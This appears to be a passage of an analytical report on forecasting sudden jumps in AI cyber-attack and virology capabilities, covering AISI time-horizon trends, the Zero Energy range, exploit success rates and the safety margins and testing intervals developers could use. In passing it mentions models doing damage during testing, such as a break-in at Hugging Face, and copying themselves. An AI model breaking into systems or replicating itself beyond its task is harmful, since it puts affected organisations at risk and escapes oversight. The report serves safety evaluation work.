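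On the simulated networks, Sonnet 4.5 kept going where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given up, and the claim does predict greater persistence. But the two models are several releases apart, and Anthropic deliberately worked on security skills in between, so the change could have had other causes.

Justen's comparison of reasoning modes and o1's lead over the newer GPT-4.5 support reinforcement learning as a cause of later gains in virology, none of which was a jump.

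In the three 2026 cases, the older model could already reason at length, so the arrival of reasoning models can't explain the jumps. More reinforcement learning could have helped in all three, since a program can check whether a copied model runs, an exploit works or a password is correct. Both Astra models also attacked Zero Energy by forming hypotheses and testing them, a habit that training by trial and error should reinforce. But better pre-training could have improved the hypotheses, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough to show which mattered more.

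## Whether the jumps could have been foreseen

Someone forecasting a hazardous skill can predict whether models will acquire it, when, and how abruptly. They may be right about one of these and wrong about the others. In early 2026, for example, a forecaster might have been sure that models would learn to exploit browser flaws, but expected this in 2028 and had no view on whether success rates would climb over one release or six.

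Developers who know that models will gain a hazardous skill have reason enough to start work on safeguards. They also need to know when the skill will arrive to decide how urgent the safeguards are, and roughly how suddenly it will arrive to decide how much a low score should reassure them.

### Forecasts in biology

Forecasters were furthest off in virology, where models had improved gradually. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated, among other things, when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test.

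According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected an AI model to match the top team only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had done so by April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. Superforecasters seem to have made the same error, since the institute reports that they, like the other group surveyed, expected such capabilities to take until 2030.

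Much of this error probably came from not knowing what models could already do. Models had outscored the median virologist for over a year before SecureBio, itself surprised by the result, published the test. Even a gradual rise would have gone unnoticed without a test to measure it. A forecaster who had seen the scores would have had little reason to choose a date after 2030.

The mistake about timing also affected estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team. o3 already could, so the experts' own reasoning supports the higher figure. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers protected models against misuse and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.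 People who expect a capability to arrive after 2030 are unlikely to press for such safeguards in 2025.

Forecasters underestimated the models on a written test but overestimated how many people would succeed at practical laboratory work. In August 2025 the research group Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions for its trial of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* lists 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts as participants. The forecasters expected far more novices to finish the core tasks than actually did. Moving every forecast earlier would therefore not have fixed both errors.

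### AISI's doubling times

Only the slower of AISI's two estimated doubling times for security tasks, eight months, was public before April's models came out. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported it in December 2025. AISI reached its 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 but published it only after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends.

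Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides a starting point for checking how far off the trends were. AISI estimates that it would succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025, about 6.2 months before announcing Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every d months, the expected value in April 2026 is

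16 × 2^(6.2/d) minutes.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Expected horizon, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025 | 27 minutes |
| 5.0 months | The slowest result when AISI left out one model | 38 minutes |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026 | 40 minutes |
| 4.1 months | The fastest result when AISI left out one model | 46 minutes |

Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, under the same token cap. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, twelve times the expected 40 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, a twelvefold rise takes almost 17 months.

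That comparison probably exaggerates the surprise, because the two figures measure different things. The 40 minutes is a horizon estimated from the whole suite, while eight hours is the length of some tasks that Mythos Preview solved. Six tasks are too few to establish an 80% success rate. A model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour tasks would solve six out of six about 26% of the time, and a model that could solve only 61% would do so about 5% of the time. The suite also has no task longer than 12 hours, so it can't show where Mythos Preview would start to fail.

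AISI later estimated that the frontier's 80% horizon was roughly 2 hours with the same cap. If that figure describes Mythos Preview or a similar model, the horizon was three times the extrapolated value, or a little over seven months ahead of trend. This agrees well with Epoch AI's separate estimate of seven months for Mythos Preview.

The 40-minute figure is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from a single estimate for one model. If Sonnet 4.5's true horizon was 10 minutes, the extrapolation gives 25 minutes, and if it was 25, it gives 62. The eight-hour figure could also be wrong, since AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on experts' estimates for the rest, and had only a few human times for the six longest tasks.

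AISI calls its fitted curve "an imperfect model" and warns that it is not a prediction. It also says its evidence can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. A horizon summarizes performance on self-contained tasks, and using it to predict a date for a specific attack requires further assumptions.

Those assumptions change the answer considerably. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per hour of human work, and its 80% horizon is h hours, it should complete The Last Ones, a 20-hour range, with probability 0.8^(20/h). AISI's 2-hour estimate for the frontier gives 11%. AISI's estimate with 50 million tokens per task is 14 hours, which gives 73%. Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint completed 60% of its runs, using up to 100 million tokens in each.

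The larger budget gives the better forecast here, although with ten runs on one range this could be luck. A more basic reason to prefer it is that, according to AISI, no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A forecaster who followed scores at a smaller budget would have been tracking models that could not finish.

### The expectation for Zero Energy

In April 2026 AISI correctly predicted that ranges without defences would become too easy for the best models, but it was wrong about how long its hardest new range would stay difficult for them.

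Accounts differ on what AISI expected. Engadget reports a prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which draws on The Guardian, says AISI expected the range to remain unsolved for at least a few months. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

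In Engadget's version, the forecast was wrong by at least four months, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and the prediction allowed for success by a model released the following January. Four months is less than one doubling at AISI's faster rate. The error could be much larger, since AISI may have thought the range would last for years. None of these reports gives the date of the prediction, so it is unclear how far ahead AISI was forecasting. A prediction made in April would have covered the next eight months of releases, but one made in October would have covered less than three.

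The range had no planted route, so AISI also had to guess whether the task was possible. A forecaster who thought there was a 50% chance that no route existed could have expected rapid progress and still bet against any model succeeding that year.

More worryingly, the errors all went one way. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI kept revising its forecasts upward during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. Forecasters who use their evidence well should revise downward about as often as upward. A run of upward revisions suggests that the forecasters should have expected faster progress than their latest trend implied.

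AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow, according to The Jakarta Post. That seems a fair description of the data, but several months of rapid progress don't show how long it will last. Earlier in the year, AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Astra results make a faster trend more likely.

### Methods that might do better

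Extending one test's scores is a poor way to predict a jump, because the scores may stay at zero until the jump happens. Ruan and colleagues (2024) proposed using many benchmarks at once. They summarise each model's results in a few general ability scores, then relate success on a harder task to those scores with an S-shaped curve. The simplest version, with one ability score A, is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bA)),

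where a and b are numbers fitted to existing models. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to agents. They forecast a general measure of capability for future models, then estimated how well an agent built on such a model would perform.

The curve can predict a steep rise from low early success rates. Suppose one generation succeeds 0.1% of the time, the next succeeds 1% of the time, and ability keeps rising by the same amount. The curve then predicts 9% for the third generation and 51% for the fourth. But evaluators who ran each of the first two models 100 times would most likely see no successes from the first and one or none from the second. They could not estimate the slope from so few successes, so they could not tell whether frequent success was two generations away or ten.

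Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks probably comes closest to a test of forecasting from many benchmarks on hazardous skills. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the index's trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, so the errors were in the same direction as AISI's. Errors of this size would be good enough for many purposes, but Epoch AI measured them after the models came out and hadn't published a forecast beforehand.

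A forecaster could predict average performance well and still be wrong about individual tasks, including the particular attack that mattered. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far each amount moved the point at which the ability appeared, and used the trend to estimate where it would appear without fine-tuning.

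*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports accurate predictions for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the models used to make the predictions. That range is enough to predict the next generation if a developer uses four times as much computation for each new generation, but not if it uses ten times as much.

The fine-tuning method might not have worked for the security cases. Snell and colleagues say that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents, which have to combine many skills. They also don't know whether it speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. And the warning is measured in computation, so a developer that improved its reinforcement learning without using much more computation could produce a skill earlier than the method predicts.

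Testing components separately is easier to apply to hazardous tasks, and Irregular already does it. High scores on its Atomic Challenges and a low score on the complete attacks in CyScenarioBench suggest that the low score could rise suddenly.

High component scores have a mixed record as warnings of a jump. When Irregular first tested them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost identical high scores on the network and exploitation challenges. Sol did not bring a jump in performance, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did. These are only two cases, but they show that similar component scores can come before either outcome.

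AISI is also developing ways to use runs with small token budgets to forecast what a model could do with a large one. This would reduce the chance of mistaking the effect of too small a budget for a real limit on the model's ability, which may be the more common error, though it would not predict what future models can do.

### The warning before Mythos Preview

In March 2026, a month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a warning based on the separate skills involved in an attack. It wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", a sentence that Carlini and colleagues later quoted. Opus 4.6 had successfully exploited Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

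Those two successes were a stronger warning than the success rate suggests. They showed that the model could occasionally do every part of the task. All the attempts together cost about $4,000, or roughly $2,000 per working exploit, which some attackers would pay. On Anthropic's later version of the test, Opus 4.6 also reached at least partial control in 15% of trials, so it came close to an exploit far more often than it finished one. The evidence supported a confident prediction that some later model would exploit flaws much more often.

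Two successes in 250 trials were too few to predict when the jump would come, since the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%. Estimating a trend would also have required a reliable rate for an earlier model, which would probably have had no successes. The gap between finding and exploiting flaws did not indicate how long it would last, either. Claude models took about a year to go from needing the Incalmo toolkit to attacking some simulated networks without it, but Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6.

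The warning gave even less indication of how abrupt the rise would be. A reader in March could reasonably have expected the rate to go from 0.8% to 5%, then to 20%. Someone who knew how reliability compounds over many steps might have thought a sharper rise was possible, but would have had no particular reason to expect 72% from the next model.

Anthropic may have known more than its readers. Carlini and colleagues' post of 7 April describes their findings with Mythos Preview "over the past month". The company was therefore testing the new model within weeks of its statement about Opus 4.6, and perhaps within days. The statement was accurate about Opus 4.6 but was already becoming a poor guide to what Anthropic could build.

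### Testing intervals and safety margins

Developers can decide whether to release a finished model without relying on forecasts, because they can test it. OpenAI tested Astra this way in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of test results that it could not rule out a Critical rating, while it still had time to strengthen the safeguards.

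Testing a model only at release would be too late to catch risks that arise earlier. A developer's own staff and agents use a model before the public does, and the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that models can do damage during testing. Capability can also jump without a new release, as AISI noted after testing the second checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Requiring tests at fixed points in training, and after any major change to the training method, would catch more of these jumps than requiring them only for each named model.

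Forecasts matter most for safeguards that take a long time to build. A safety margin is the distance below a dangerous threshold at which a developer starts to act as if a model had reached it. Measured in months of progress at the usual rate, the margin has to cover

time between tests + time to build safeguards + the lead a new model might have over the trend.

Suppose a developer tests every three months, needs three months to build safeguards, and allows for a model seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview was on Epoch AI's central estimate. The developer then needs a margin of 13 months. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 6.8-fold over that period. If an agent also has a constant chance of failing per hour of work, its success rate on a task would rise from 0.9% to 50%. The developer should therefore act as if frequent success were imminent once a model succeeds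 about 0.9% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored 0.8% on the Firefox test, so Anthropic was already close to that threshold.

A success rate that low is hard to measure. Ten runs would produce no successes 91% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 330 runs. Those runs would cost about $3,300 at the roughly $10 AISI pays for an average capture-the-flag attempt. They would cost about $140,000 per model on a range like Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429 per run. A large developer could afford this, but perhaps not every outside evaluator could.

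Testing more often makes the margin easier to measure. Monthly tests shorten it from 13 months to 11 and raise the success rate that should trigger action from 0.9% to 3%. At that rate, about 100 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

More frequent tests can't do much about the largest term, the possibility that a model arrives far ahead of trend. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview was 13 months ahead of trend. Allowing for that lead with tests every three months would mean acting when a model succeeds about once in 90,000 attempts, which is too rare to detect by counting complete successes. A developer that wants that much protection would have to act on partial progress instead, such as a model reaching partial control in 15% of trials. It would sometimes build safeguards a generation or two before they were needed, but for filters and monitoring that seems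 a small drawback compared with having none ready.

Open models need a wider margin, because a developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open models to match Astra's security skills during 2027, citing AISI's finding that they lag the frontier by four to six months. Counting from Astra's launch in September 2026, that lag gives a date between January and March 2027.

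This forecast is easier than the ones that failed, because GPT-6 Astra has already shown that a model can have the skill, and only the date is in doubt. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of their security risks done in 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
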